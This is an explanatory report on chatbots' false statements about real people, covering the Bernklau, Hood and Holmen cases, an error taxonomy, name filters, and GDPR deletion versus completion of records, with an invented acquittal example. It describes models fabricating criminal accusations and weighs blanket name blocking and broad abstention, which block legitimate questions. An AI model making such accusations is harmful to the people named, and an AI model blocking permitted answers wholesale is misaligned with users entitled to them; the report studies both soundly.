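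A refusal can also reveal that a deletion took place. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that outsiders may be able to infer which targets a developer removed, even when they can't retrieve the removed knowledge. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found that unlearning leaves detectable traces in a model's answers, even to questions unrelated to the forgotten material. Because the second finding applies to unlearning in general, a developer can't avoid the problem just by letting the model make up answers instead of refusing.

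Still, some refusals are more conspicuous than others. If a model answers "blank" to a question about one author but describes every other author in full sentences, the reply strongly suggests a deletion. ReVa and FASD both draw on the way a model already responds when it can't answer, so their refusals should be less noticeable. Frequent abstention makes deletions harder to detect only for little-known people, because everybody expects a model to be able to identify a head of government.

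The evidence for all three methods relies on automated judges, whose rules favour some kinds of reply. The instructions to GPT-4 in the attention-shifting test defined a fabrication as plausible but incorrect information, so the answer "nobody" doesn't count as one. The ReVa tests detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I don't know" and single words such as "sorry" and "unclear". When GPT-4.1-mini classified 4,000 replies, it rejected about one in eight of the refusals that this search had detected. FASD's refusal scores are based on 50 replies per model. These errors are too small to explain the large differences between methods, but people would need to read the answers to confirm a claim of 0% fabrication.

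The models are also small, most with between 4 and 8 billion weights. The largest, a 13-billion-weight model in the attention-shifting study, answered medical questions rather than questions about people. The models learned many of the forgotten facts through brief further training on invented profiles, which is probably easier to reverse than training on years of news coverage from the web.

Larger current models may need less of this training, because some of them already abstain on most questions they can't answer. The difficult part might be making a well-known name unfamiliar enough that such a model abstains on it too. Nobody has yet tried these methods on such a model and counted the false statements it makes about real people.

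## False accusations in practice and the use of name filters

Outside the laboratory, most evidence about false statements comes from people who looked themselves up in a chatbot, found an accusation and complained. The cases of Martin Bernklau, Brian Hood and Arve Hjalmar Holmen are among the best documented. They show how models can build a false accusation out of true fragments, but no published account traces any of them to data removal, so they don't show that removal causes such accusations.

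### What the accusations were built from

Bernklau covered trials in the German town of Tübingen for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it presented his articles. He read out the answers in a television report, and the video platform alugha has a transcript. One answer described him as a 54-year-old facing charges of child abuse, and another as a 37-year-old drug addict who had escaped and taken hostages. Copilot also gave his address, phone number and directions to his home.

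The crimes were real, and he had reported on them. The two ages can't both be his, so Copilot probably took them from different defendants. It made a similar mistake with a play about the mass murderer Fritz Haarmann. Copilot found the play on Bernklau's culture blog and named him as its author, according to The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024).

In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne suggests that the model had learned to associate Bernklau's name with words for crimes because his byline appeared on so many crime stories. This is plausible, but Copilot also searches the web, and another of its errors probably came from misreading pages it had just retrieved. When Bernklau entered the name of a Tübingen judge he knew, Copilot named the judge as the culprit in a sexual abuse case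 that the judge had decided a few weeks earlier. A judgment that recent is unlikely to have been in the model's training data. If Copilot also misread search results about Bernklau, removing his articles from the training data would not have prevented the accusations.

Prosecutors declined to act because no real person had written the accusations. After Bavaria's data protection authority contacted Microsoft, the stories disappeared for three days, then came back. Later the journalist's name seemed to be blocked altogether, although he told The Register that the answers kept changing, sometimes by the hour. Ibrahim (2026), in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, reported in May that the journalist's attempt to take legal action had initially failed.

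In 2005, Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and blew the whistle. ChatGPT falsely described him as one of the criminals in the scandal and as having spent 30 months in jail. In The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, he recalls answers of five or six paragraphs, some of them entirely correct about names, dates and places. A reader who checked only those details could reasonably have trusted the rest.

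In April 2023 Hood, by then a local politician in the state of Victoria, announced that he would sue OpenAI. The company ignored his lawyers' letter at first, then pointed to a disclaimer about accuracy. Eventually it corrected how the newer version of ChatGPT described his role and made the older version return an error message when someone asked about his past.

Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Hood says he dropped it because a trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and the changes had reduced the damages he could expect. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reports that Hood's lawyer confirmed a settlement in which OpenAI agreed to remove the false content.

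Holmen, a Norwegian, had no public profile and had never faced a criminal charge. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third. It said the two boys had died in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim and that he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Austrian privacy organisation filed with Norway's data protection authority, lists the true details: Trondheim is his home town, he has three sons, and the sons' age gap in the story is close to the real one.

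Nobody has explained how those details got into the answer. noyb searched newspaper archives and found no murder case connected with Holmen's name. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that he had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and that noyb has released only a screenshot of the accusation. A chatbot can draw on anything earlier in a conversation, so Holmen may have supplied some of the details. Others could be correct by chance, such as Trondheim, which is one of Norway's largest cities. noyb says the story could be reproduced from other user accounts but has shared no evidence of this, and The Decoder could not reproduce it with ChatGPT or four other chatbots.

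OpenAI sent Holmen a template reply. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, the company says the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it has since updated its models. In the complaint, noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and retrain the model to describe Holmen accurately, and suggests a fine. In November 2026 noyb still listed the case as pending, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission was in charge of it by then.

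### Eight kinds of error about people

Magnussen and Böhme sort false statements about people into eight kinds. They drew the first five from incident databases, noyb's complaints and research on model errors, then extended the list after discussions with other experts. A single answer can contain several kinds.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The statement is false, sometimes with an invented source | An invented newspaper report of a harassment claim against Jonathan Turley |
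| Role | The event is real, but the person played a different part in it | Hood as a criminal in the scandal he exposed |
| Relation | Two people or organisations are connected, but in a different way | Celina Euchner as the wife of a rapper she had interviewed |
| Identity | The model confuses or merges people with similar names | The actor Michael Jordan with an athlete's birthplace |
| Time | The information is outdated or misdated | Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister in 2024, after she had resigned |
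| Location | The place is wrong | Barack Obama as born in Kenya |
| Context | The model moves information into the wrong setting | A Bob Marley lyric about shooting a sheriff as an interview answer |
| Inference | The model draws an unsupported conclusion | Alice as a mother because she is a woman |

Holmen's case counts as an error of fact, because he had no connection with any murder. Bernklau's and Hood's cases are errors of role. In a pure error of role or relation, every detail is true and only the link between them is false, which makes the error hard to catch. Someone who searches for Bernklau's name and one of the crimes will find real articles that contain both, and may take them as confirmation.

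The error is also hard to delete, because the training text may contain no false sentence. "Bernklau reported on the trial" and "the defendant abused his stepdaughter" are both true. As heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* points out, showing users the newspaper articles behind an answer would not correct the model's misreading of them.

Real cases often mix misplaced facts with invented ones. Hood remembers guilty pleas and heavy fines in the bribery case, but the jail term was certainly not his and may have been invented. Magnussen and Böhme give the example of Clyde Vanel, a New York state politician who had called for somebody else to resign over sexual harassment. A model made him the accused, then added that he had lost his committee posts. After putting a person in the wrong role, a model can apparently invent details that suit the role.

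Whether a false answer is an error of relation or an error of fact depends on the person's real connections, which can be disputed. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights organisation. It replied that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Magnussen and Böhme classify this as an error of relation, because the model called Walters the foundation's treasurer when he had only received an award from it. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes him as one of its media spokespeople, while Thorne says he never worked for it. Under the taxonomy, the same answer would be an error of fact if he had had no connection with the foundation.

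Walters sued OpenAI and lost. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) finds the outcome hard to dispute under American law. Only the journalist had received the statement. He knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, and he concluded that the statement was false before acting on it.

Newer systems still get people's roles wrong. In July 2026, UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, described a Google AI summary that had picked up the names of an illustrator and of Cheryl Grimmer, a three-year-old who disappeared in 1970, and called the illustrator her alleged murderer. Google corrected the summary quickly.

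None of this shows how common such errors are. Magnussen and Böhme found very few documented cases, many of which involved a formal complaint, and they believe many more go unreported. People are more likely to complain about an invented murder than about a wrong birthplace, so the known cases probably overrepresent crime.

### Whether removal played any part

The order of events counts against removal as the cause in the three main cases, because each company's known intervention came after the accusation. Copilot also had plenty of material showing that Bernklau was a reporter. When the stories about him returned after three days, they were the same as before, so the deletion had failed but had not produced a new error.

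Earlier removals are harder to exclude. A developer may have scrubbed or deduplicated the text years before anyone complained. Outsiders usually can't find out what it removed about a particular person, and the developer may not know either. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) concerns someone who asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data is not indexed by person. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of the person. OpenAI found no instances of the complainant's email address.

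OpenAI also promised to filter the complainant's verified details out of future training. The removal is likely to be partial, since a filter that looks for an email address will miss a news story that mentions only the name. It is unknown whether this makes later models less accurate about the complainant.

Thorne proposes removing Bernklau's byline from the articles, which might help him because it would break the connection between him and the crimes. Removing the word "reporter" and keeping his name would strengthen that connection. Partial removal could therefore make the same false accusation less or more likely, depending on which fragment is removed. Even Thorne's removal would have to cover the pages that Copilot finds by searching as well as the training data, and Bernklau would lose the credit for his work.

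### What a name filter stops

A name filter blocks every answer that contains the name, whatever the source of the error. In the earlier formula, the share of questions answered falls to zero, so the shares of false and right answers also fall to zero, however unreliable the underlying model is.

A name filter protects someone only after an error has been noticed and reported. Blocking Bernklau's name did not protect the judge in Tübingen, although Copilot had made the same kind of mistake about both men. A filter that matches an exact name can also miss a misspelling.

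A complete block even prevents a chatbot from clearing the person it protects. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, Copilot did clear Bernklau at some point, using the television report to explain that an AI system had falsely labelled him a criminal. In September 2024 a user in the United States received a similar explanation, which Thorne says Microsoft had prepared in advance. Magnussen and Böhme describe the block on his name as complete, but these answers suggest that it was temporary or applied only in some places.

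Name filters would also harm people who share a name. In 2023 a businessman named Jeffrey Battle sued Microsoft. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* (2023), he alleged that Bing's AI summaries had attributed Jeffrey Leon Battle's conviction for seditious conspiracy to him. Blocking both names would stop the confusion, but it would also hide the businessman's work and the other man's conviction, which is a matter of public record. Blocking only the longer name might not help, because a summary could use the shorter one and still mention the conviction.

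The block defeated the purpose of Bernklau's original question, which was to learn whether people could find his articles. Nobody has measured how many readers or possible employers he lost because of it. He is now retired, so losing blog readers may matter more to him than losing employers. But a working freelance reporter in his position could lose commissions without learning why.

noyb objects to filters for a different reason. Its lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli argues that companies can't just hide false information from users while still processing it internally. For the person's reputation, what users see matters most, and a working filter does stop them from seeing the accusation. But the objection has practical force if the filter fails, or if another product uses the same model without it.

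### The operators' case for saying nothing

Operators can argue that a missing biography does much less harm than a false accusation. Suppose that a right answer about a person does an amount of good b, a wrong one does an amount of harm h, and silence does neither. If the model is right with probability p, answering is better than silence only when

p × b > (1 − p) × h, or p > h ÷ (b + h).

If a false accusation is 50 times as harmful as a right answer is useful, the model has to be right more than 98% of the time for its answers to do more good than harm. If a wrong birth year is only twice as harmful as a right one is useful, 67% is enough. The number 50 is invented, but most people would probably accept a high number for a false accusation of child murder.

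The argument is strong for Holmen because strangers have little legitimate need for a chatbot's account of his family, so almost nothing is lost if it doesn't answer. It is weaker for Hood because voters have good reasons to ask about a politician's part in a bribery scandal. Since the threshold depends on the question, the argument supports abstaining on dangerous or uncertain questions more than blocking a name altogether. For example, a filter on Bernklau's name also blocks questions about what he wrote on the theatre, which prevents very little harm.

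Operators also say that they have no finer tool. When noyb complained about ChatGPT's inaccuracy in an earlier case, OpenAI said, according to heise online, that it could block data about the complainant, but that the block would affect everything about the person, including true information. That complaint, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, was still pending in December 2025. Hood's case is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI corrected the description of his role in the newer version of ChatGPT. But correcting what a model says about one well-documented scandal is easier than checking everything it might say about a person.

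The law may further encourage operators to block names quickly and broadly where they face liability for false statements but none for leaving somebody out. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports a preliminary decision in which a German court held Google liable for AI summaries that wrongly tied two Munich publishers to scams, and barred it from repeating the claims. Walters's defeat in the United States points the other way.

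Magnussen and Böhme suggest a broader measure, training models to refuse questions about people who are not famous. This could have protected Holmen before he had reason to complain. But it would also block questions about local journalists such as Bernklau, who may want strangers to find them.

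## Exculpatory facts and the choice between deleting and completing a record

An operator can also respond to a damaging record by adding the missing facts instead of deleting it. Someone acquitted of a criminal charge may be better off with a model that can report the acquittal than with one that outputs nothing about the case, provided the model includes the acquittal whenever it reports the charge.

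Anna Berg is an invented accountant who worked at Nordhaven, an equally invented trading firm. Suppose a model's training data contains four true statements:

1. Anna Berg was an accountant at Nordhaven.
2. Police investigated Nordhaven for fraud.
3. Prosecutors charged Anna Berg with fraud in 2019.
4. A court acquitted Anna Berg in 2021.

### What each deletion would leave

| Treatment | What the text then supports | What could go wrong |
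|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | She faced a fraud charge and a court acquitted her | The model mentions the charge and omits the acquittal |
| Delete everything about her | Police investigated Nordhaven | The model guesses, as it might about any stranger |
| Delete only the charge | A court acquitted her of something | The model infers the charge or invents a different one |
| Delete only the acquittal | Prosecutors charged her with fraud | The model says that a court convicted her |
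| Delete only her name | A court acquitted a Nordhaven accountant of fraud | The model names one of her colleagues |
| Add a clear statement of the acquittal | She faced a fraud charge and a court acquitted her | The model tells people about a charge they had never heard of |

Deleting only the charge achieves little, because an acquittal implies a charge and the second statement suggests which one. The model could still infer "fraud", which reveals what she wanted removed, or guess "embezzlement", which is false.

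Deleting everything is closest to what most people mean by being forgotten, but a developer will rarely manage it. If the developer removes the court coverage but leaves an old staff page, the model still has the first two statements, that she was an accountant and that there was a fraud investigation at her firm. It no longer has the acquittal, which would contradict the obvious guess that she was guilty.

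An acquittal can go missing even though nobody would ask a developer to delete only that fact. This can happen if the newspaper that reported it blocks crawlers, or if fifty stories covered the charge and one short item covered the verdict.

### How true statements can mislead

With the acquittal gone, a model could truthfully answer a question about Anna with "She is an accountant whom prosecutors charged with fraud in 2019." If courts convicted 80 of every 100 people charged with fraud, a reader who knew about the charge but not the acquittal, the most important fact, could reasonably think she was 80% likely to be guilty.

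Whether this counts as an accuracy failure depends on the definition. Magnussen and Böhme propose measuring how far a model departs from the information it receives. The answer about Anna is accurate by that standard, because the model repeated what it received. Solove's broader concept of distortion also covers misleading information. It is the better standard here, because Anna's reputation suffers equally whether the model lost the acquittal or never had it.

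A count of false answers would miss the problem, so a test needs a second measure:

unqualified-charge share = answers that give the charge without the acquittal ÷ answers that give the charge.

If 60 of 100 answers mention the charge and 45 of those omit the acquittal, the omission rate among those 60 is 75%, even if none of the answers is false.

The incomplete record may also encourage fabrication. A model trained on court reports has seen many charges followed by sentences, so if a user asks what sentence Anna received, a prison term is a likely continuation. The model would have less information from which to invent an answer about a complete stranger. This argument is based on how models learn, and an experiment could overturn it, for instance by showing that models abstain when asked about outcomes they have never seen.

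### What European law lets her ask for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has three provisions that bear on Anna's choice.

| Provision | What it says | How it applies to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d), accuracy | Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever controls the data must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccuracies without delay, having regard to the purpose of the processing. | A record that stops in 2019 is out of date. |
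| Article 16, correction and completion | People can have inaccurate data corrected. Taking the purpose into account, they can also have incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement. | She can ask for the acquittal to appear with the charge. |
| Article 17, erasure | People can have data erased on certain grounds, subject to exceptions. | She can ask for the charge to disappear. |

Article 16 matters most when the record omits Anna's acquittal. Prosecutors did charge her, so the sentence about the charge is accurate. She claims that the record is incomplete, which the article treats separately from inaccuracy.

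Article 17 gives six grounds for erasure:

- the data is no longer necessary for its purpose;
- the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains;
- the person objects and no overriding reason justifies continuing;
- the processing was unlawful;
- another law requires erasure;
- an online service collected the data from a child.

The exceptions protect freedom of expression and information, legal duties and public tasks, public health, legal claims, and archives or research that erasure would seriously impair. Anna could argue that a chatbot does not need information about an old charge that failed in court. The chatbot's operator could reply that the public has a right to know about the Nordhaven trial, an argument that would be stronger if Anna had been the firm's chief executive.

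Under Article 18, a person can have the use of a disputed fact restricted while the operator checks it. A name filter could do this, although the restriction is meant to last only as long as the check.

### Search results that must show the outcome

The European Union's highest court has considered a real case much like Anna's. In *GC and Others v CNIL*, four people had asked Google to remove links from search results for their names. Google refused, and CNIL, the French data protection authority, closed their complaints. One of the four, a politician known as BH, was a subject of an investigation into party funding that opened in 1995. A judicial order discharged him in 2010, but most of the linked articles dated from the start of the investigation and so did not mention how it ended.

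The Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) held that reports of criminal proceedings are data about offences, even if the offence was never proved. EU law restricts the use of such data. The Court also repeated that processing accurate data can become unlawful once the data is no longer necessary for its original purpose.

It then set out what a search engine must do when someone asks for the removal of links about an earlier stage of a case:

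1. Weigh the circumstances, including the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time elapsed, the person's role in public life and the consequences for them.
2. Remove the links if the person's rights outweigh the public's interest in finding the articles, as they generally do.
3. If the links stay, arrange the results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position. Pages about the outcome must come first.

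The third step is the closest EU case law comes to a duty to complete a record. It applies at the latest when the person makes a request. It appears in the Court's reasoning but not in the formal answers at the end of the judgment. The press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-136/17* (2019), repeats it. The Court left the French court to decide on BH's own links.

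There is a good argument for extending the duty to chatbots. The Court was concerned that a search on a name gives users a structured overview from which they can build a profile of the person, and a chatbot writes that profile for them. Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026) reports that the European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online services. This classification supports the comparison but doesn't settle what the GDPR requires, because the GDPR is a different law.

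The comparison is also limited because the Court based a search engine's responsibility on its display of links, and a chatbot's answer may contain none. A paragraph also has no exact equivalent of "first place on the list". The natural counterpart would be a rule that any answer mentioning the charge must also state the acquittal, prominently enough that nobody misses it.

A second difference is that removing one link from a list does not change the others, while removing text from a model's training data can leave fragments that the model recombines. Putting removal before completion, as the Court did, therefore makes sense for links. For models, it works well for a private person whose data a developer can remove almost completely, but less well for someone whose staff page and employer will stay in the model.

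### What regulators have done about language models

In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for an unnamed public figure. Fortune (2024) reports that Max Schrems, noyb's chairman, confirmed he was that person. According to the complaint, OpenAI told him that it could not stop ChatGPT from generating the wrong date, and it failed to disclose which data had led to the date or where that data came from. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes OpenAI's reply that factual accuracy in these models is still "an area of active research".

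The Austrian authority first tried to arrange a settlement. In September 2024 it decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 a complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator took it on. That is the last entry in noyb's case log, which still listed the complaint as pending 19 months after filing. The section on older cases in noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) has nine headings, none about this complaint.

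A birth date is about the simplest thing to correct, since it has one right value and an official document to prove it. The case has produced no known ruling even on that, so it gives Anna little to rely on.

The Data Protection Commission's settlement with OpenAI over another person's data again relied on removal, although the case concerned access and objection rather than accuracy. OpenAI promised to filter the person's details out of future training. The settlement came almost two years after the person's first request, and the regulator treated the dispute as resolved when the person did not answer its invitation to object.

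There has been little formal enforcement. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the regulator's decision as Europe's only final GDPR decision about ChatGPT's launch period. The violations it lists concern the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and age checks, so the decision would not have settled Anna's question even if the court had upheld it. The court had not yet published its reasons, and the regulator could still appeal.

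The same article credits regulators for their informal pressure. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, introduced age checks and let people opt out of training. Removal has also become the easier request to make. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* describes the form but says it won't solve the problem of false information.

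In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which national data protection authorities sit, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation. According to the National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the board acknowledges in the draft that a developer may not know what it has collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn what it has learned. Not knowing what was collected makes it hard to complete a record as well as to delete it, because an operator that doesn't know it holds the charge has no reason to look for the acquittal.

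Lawyers also disagree about whether these rights cover invented statements. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen asks whether every fabricated statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. In *Data subject rights in the era of AI*, Silva Gomes (2025) examines whether the right to correction covers incorrect inferences. Anna's charge avoids the first question because it really happened, but an invented conviction may still raise it. In its annual report, noyb warns that a reform package proposed by the European Commission would change the definition of personal data.

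### The case for deletion

Anna might not want anyone to know that she stood trial, whatever the verdict. If the record were completed, every future employer who asked a chatbot about her would learn that prosecutors once thought she was a fraudster. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad connect the right to be forgotten with the idea that old digital traces should not define people indefinitely. Adding the acquittal can't provide that relief, because an acquittal makes sense only alongside the accusation.

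Legal restrictions on offence data are another reason to delete a record rather than complete it. To add a statement of Anna's acquittal, a developer must process the kind of data that the GDPR restricts most, even though the statement favours her. Developers must also process no more personal data than they need, and a chatbot for booking trains doesn't need any information about Anna's trial. The EDPS (2025), which supervises the EU's own institutions, tells them to check whether synthetic or anonymised data would be enough before they use personal data in generative AI.

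A rough calculation shows when the risk of repeating the charge outweighs the benefit of explaining it. Completing the record does less harm than deleting it if

m × d < f × g,

where m is the share of answers that mention the charge after completion, d is the share of their readers who think worse of her despite the acquittal, f is the share of answers that falsely accuse her after deletion, and g is the share of readers who believe the false accusation.

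Suppose that m is 60%, d is 10% and g is 90%. Completion then damages her reputation with 6% of the people who ask. If the model falsely accuses her in 2% of answers after deletion, deletion damages it with 1.8%, so deletion is better. If it falsely accuses her in 10%, the figure is 9% and completion is better. The incomplete record is much worse than either. If 60% of answers mention only the charge and 80% of their readers assume she is guilty, the incomplete record damages her reputation with 48% of the people who ask.

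These invented numbers illustrate what the choice depends on. If a model reliably abstains after deletion, f is small and the case for deleting is stronger. The case is also stronger if the public assumes that any accusation has some truth to it, because d is then large.

The calculation leaves out people who hear about the charge elsewhere. If the old articles remain on the web, somebody may read one and then ask a chatbot how the trial ended. If the information about Anna has been removed from the model, that person won't learn from it that she was cleared. For BH, whose case the national press covered, completion may therefore do more good than deletion. For an accountant who appeared twice in a local newspaper, it seems better to delete almost everything and have the model reliably decline to answer. Hutson and colleagues argue that remedies involving unlearning should be proportionate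 to the harm, a principle that fits this distinction better than it fits one rule for everybody.

### Ways to add the missing fact

An operator that chooses to complete a record can edit the model, add documents to its training data, or have it look up a current source when it answers.

Model editing changes selected weights so that a particular name leads to a particular fact. Many methods treat one part of a layer as a lookup table. The model represents Anna's name as a list of numbers k, and multiplying it by the weights W gives a result, Wk, that carries information about her to later layers. To replace this result with a new one, v, a simple edit uses

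new W = W + (v − Wk) × kᵀ ÷ (k · k).

Here k · k is the list multiplied by itself, number by number, and added up. With the new weights, Anna's name gives exactly v. The trouble is what happens to another name, k′, whose result shifts by

(v − Wk) × (k′ · k) ÷ (k · k).

Suppose the last fraction is 0.3 for a colleague whom the same court convicted. His result then moves 30% as much as Anna's, so a correction that clears her could begin to clear him too. More careful methods reduce the disturbance to text the model sees often, so they should protect obscure people least.

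The edit may also not correct the model's answers to every question about Anna, as the earlier findings on question formats suggest. A model that correctly answers "Was Anna Berg acquitted?" might still give a wrong answer to "Does Anna Berg have a criminal record?" An operator therefore has to test the model on what follows from the acquittal, as well as on the sentence the operator added.

Deletion also has side effects, so a fair comparison should treat both interventions as imperfect. Zhang and colleagues compared their unlearning method with ten others on TOFU. When the models had to forget 10 of the 200 authors, five of the ten other methods scored zero for general usefulness, while theirs scored 0.61. A single very low component can bring the score to zero, but no operator would release a model with that result to spare one person embarrassment.

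They also tested prompts that combined questions about forgotten and remembered material, similar to a request to describe Anna's career without the charge. Their method did best there too, but it scored only 0.44 and 0.47, compared with 0.72 and 0.77 on the main test. The two tests use different metrics, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Adding documents is less disruptive, because the model learns the acquittal the way it learns everything else. The experiments on repeated biographies suggest that one short notice may not be enough, particularly against fifty stories about the charge. A developer could add several differently worded accounts, each giving the charge and the acquittal in the same sentence so that deduplication or filtering is less likely to separate them. This may do less damage than substitute facts, since true passages about a person rarely contradict one another.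 But Anna would have to wait for the next round of training, and the added text would make the model better at recognizing her name. If a later removal took out the acquittal, she could be worse off than before.

Looking up a source avoids the wait. The system searches a collection of documents, gives the model the best matches along with the user's question, and has the model write an answer from them. An operator can add the judgment to the collection the day it appears, and the user can check the link.

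The search must find the acquittal, though. Suppose that 50 articles mention only Anna's charge, two report the acquittal, and the system picks five of the 52 at random. The chance that it picks at least one report of the acquittal is

1 − (47 × 46) ÷ (52 × 51) ≈ 18%.

Real systems rank articles by relevance, but that ranking could well favour the old stories when the question is about "Anna Berg fraud". One remedy is for the system to run a second search, specifically for the outcome, whenever a draft answer mentions a charge, and then give both facts or neither. This would apply the Court's rule on search results to a written answer. Unlike a correction made name by name, it would also protect people who had never made a request.

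The rule has a drawback when the case is still open or nobody published the verdict. The system would then have to omit the charge, even where the public has a strong interest in it, or include it and state plainly that it found no outcome. The second option is better when the accused is a minister awaiting trial.

Copilot falsely accused Bernklau, apparently because it misread accurate pages, so relying on search alone is risky. A system can retrieve Anna's acquittal and still attribute it to someone else. A short statement that names the person, the charge and the outcome together is therefore probably safer source material than a long court report that names a dozen people.

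### Who decides what the record should contain

"Accurate context" is easy to define for Anna because, in the example, she is charged and then fully acquitted. It is harder to define for BH, who was discharged by an order after an investigation. A model that said a court had acquitted him at trial would be wrong, although the error would be in his favour. Other cases end in a partial conviction, a settlement or a successful appeal, and the parties often disagree about which details are fair to include.

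Anna should have a say, since she knows which facts are missing and Article 16 lets her supply a statement. But she shouldn't decide alone, because a person convicted on one count and acquitted on another would have an incentive to submit only the acquittal, which would make the record misleading in the opposite direction. The operator can't be trusted to decide alone either, because deleting a name takes less work than reading a court file.

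In *GC and Others*, the Court gave the first assessment to the search engine, under the supervision of national authorities. The operator must therefore judge the public interest in a stranger's criminal case. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB's draft guidelines recognise that some such assessments belong partly to other authorities and courts. A sensible division would let private individuals choose between deletion and completion, and leave the choice to an authority when the public interest is in dispute. A completed record should closely follow the wording of the official decision, include the charge, outcome, date and any appeal, and omit adjectives such as "disgraced" or "innocent".

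Even the official decision may be hard to use, because the Court's judgment refers to the four applicants only by their initials, to protect them. A model trained on the judgment couldn't connect BH's discharge with the politician named in the old newspaper stories. When courts hide names in this way, they remove the person's name from the exculpatory fact, while the accusation stays in the press under their full name. To complete the record, the person would have to prove to the operator that the initials are theirs and agree to have their name linked with the case again.
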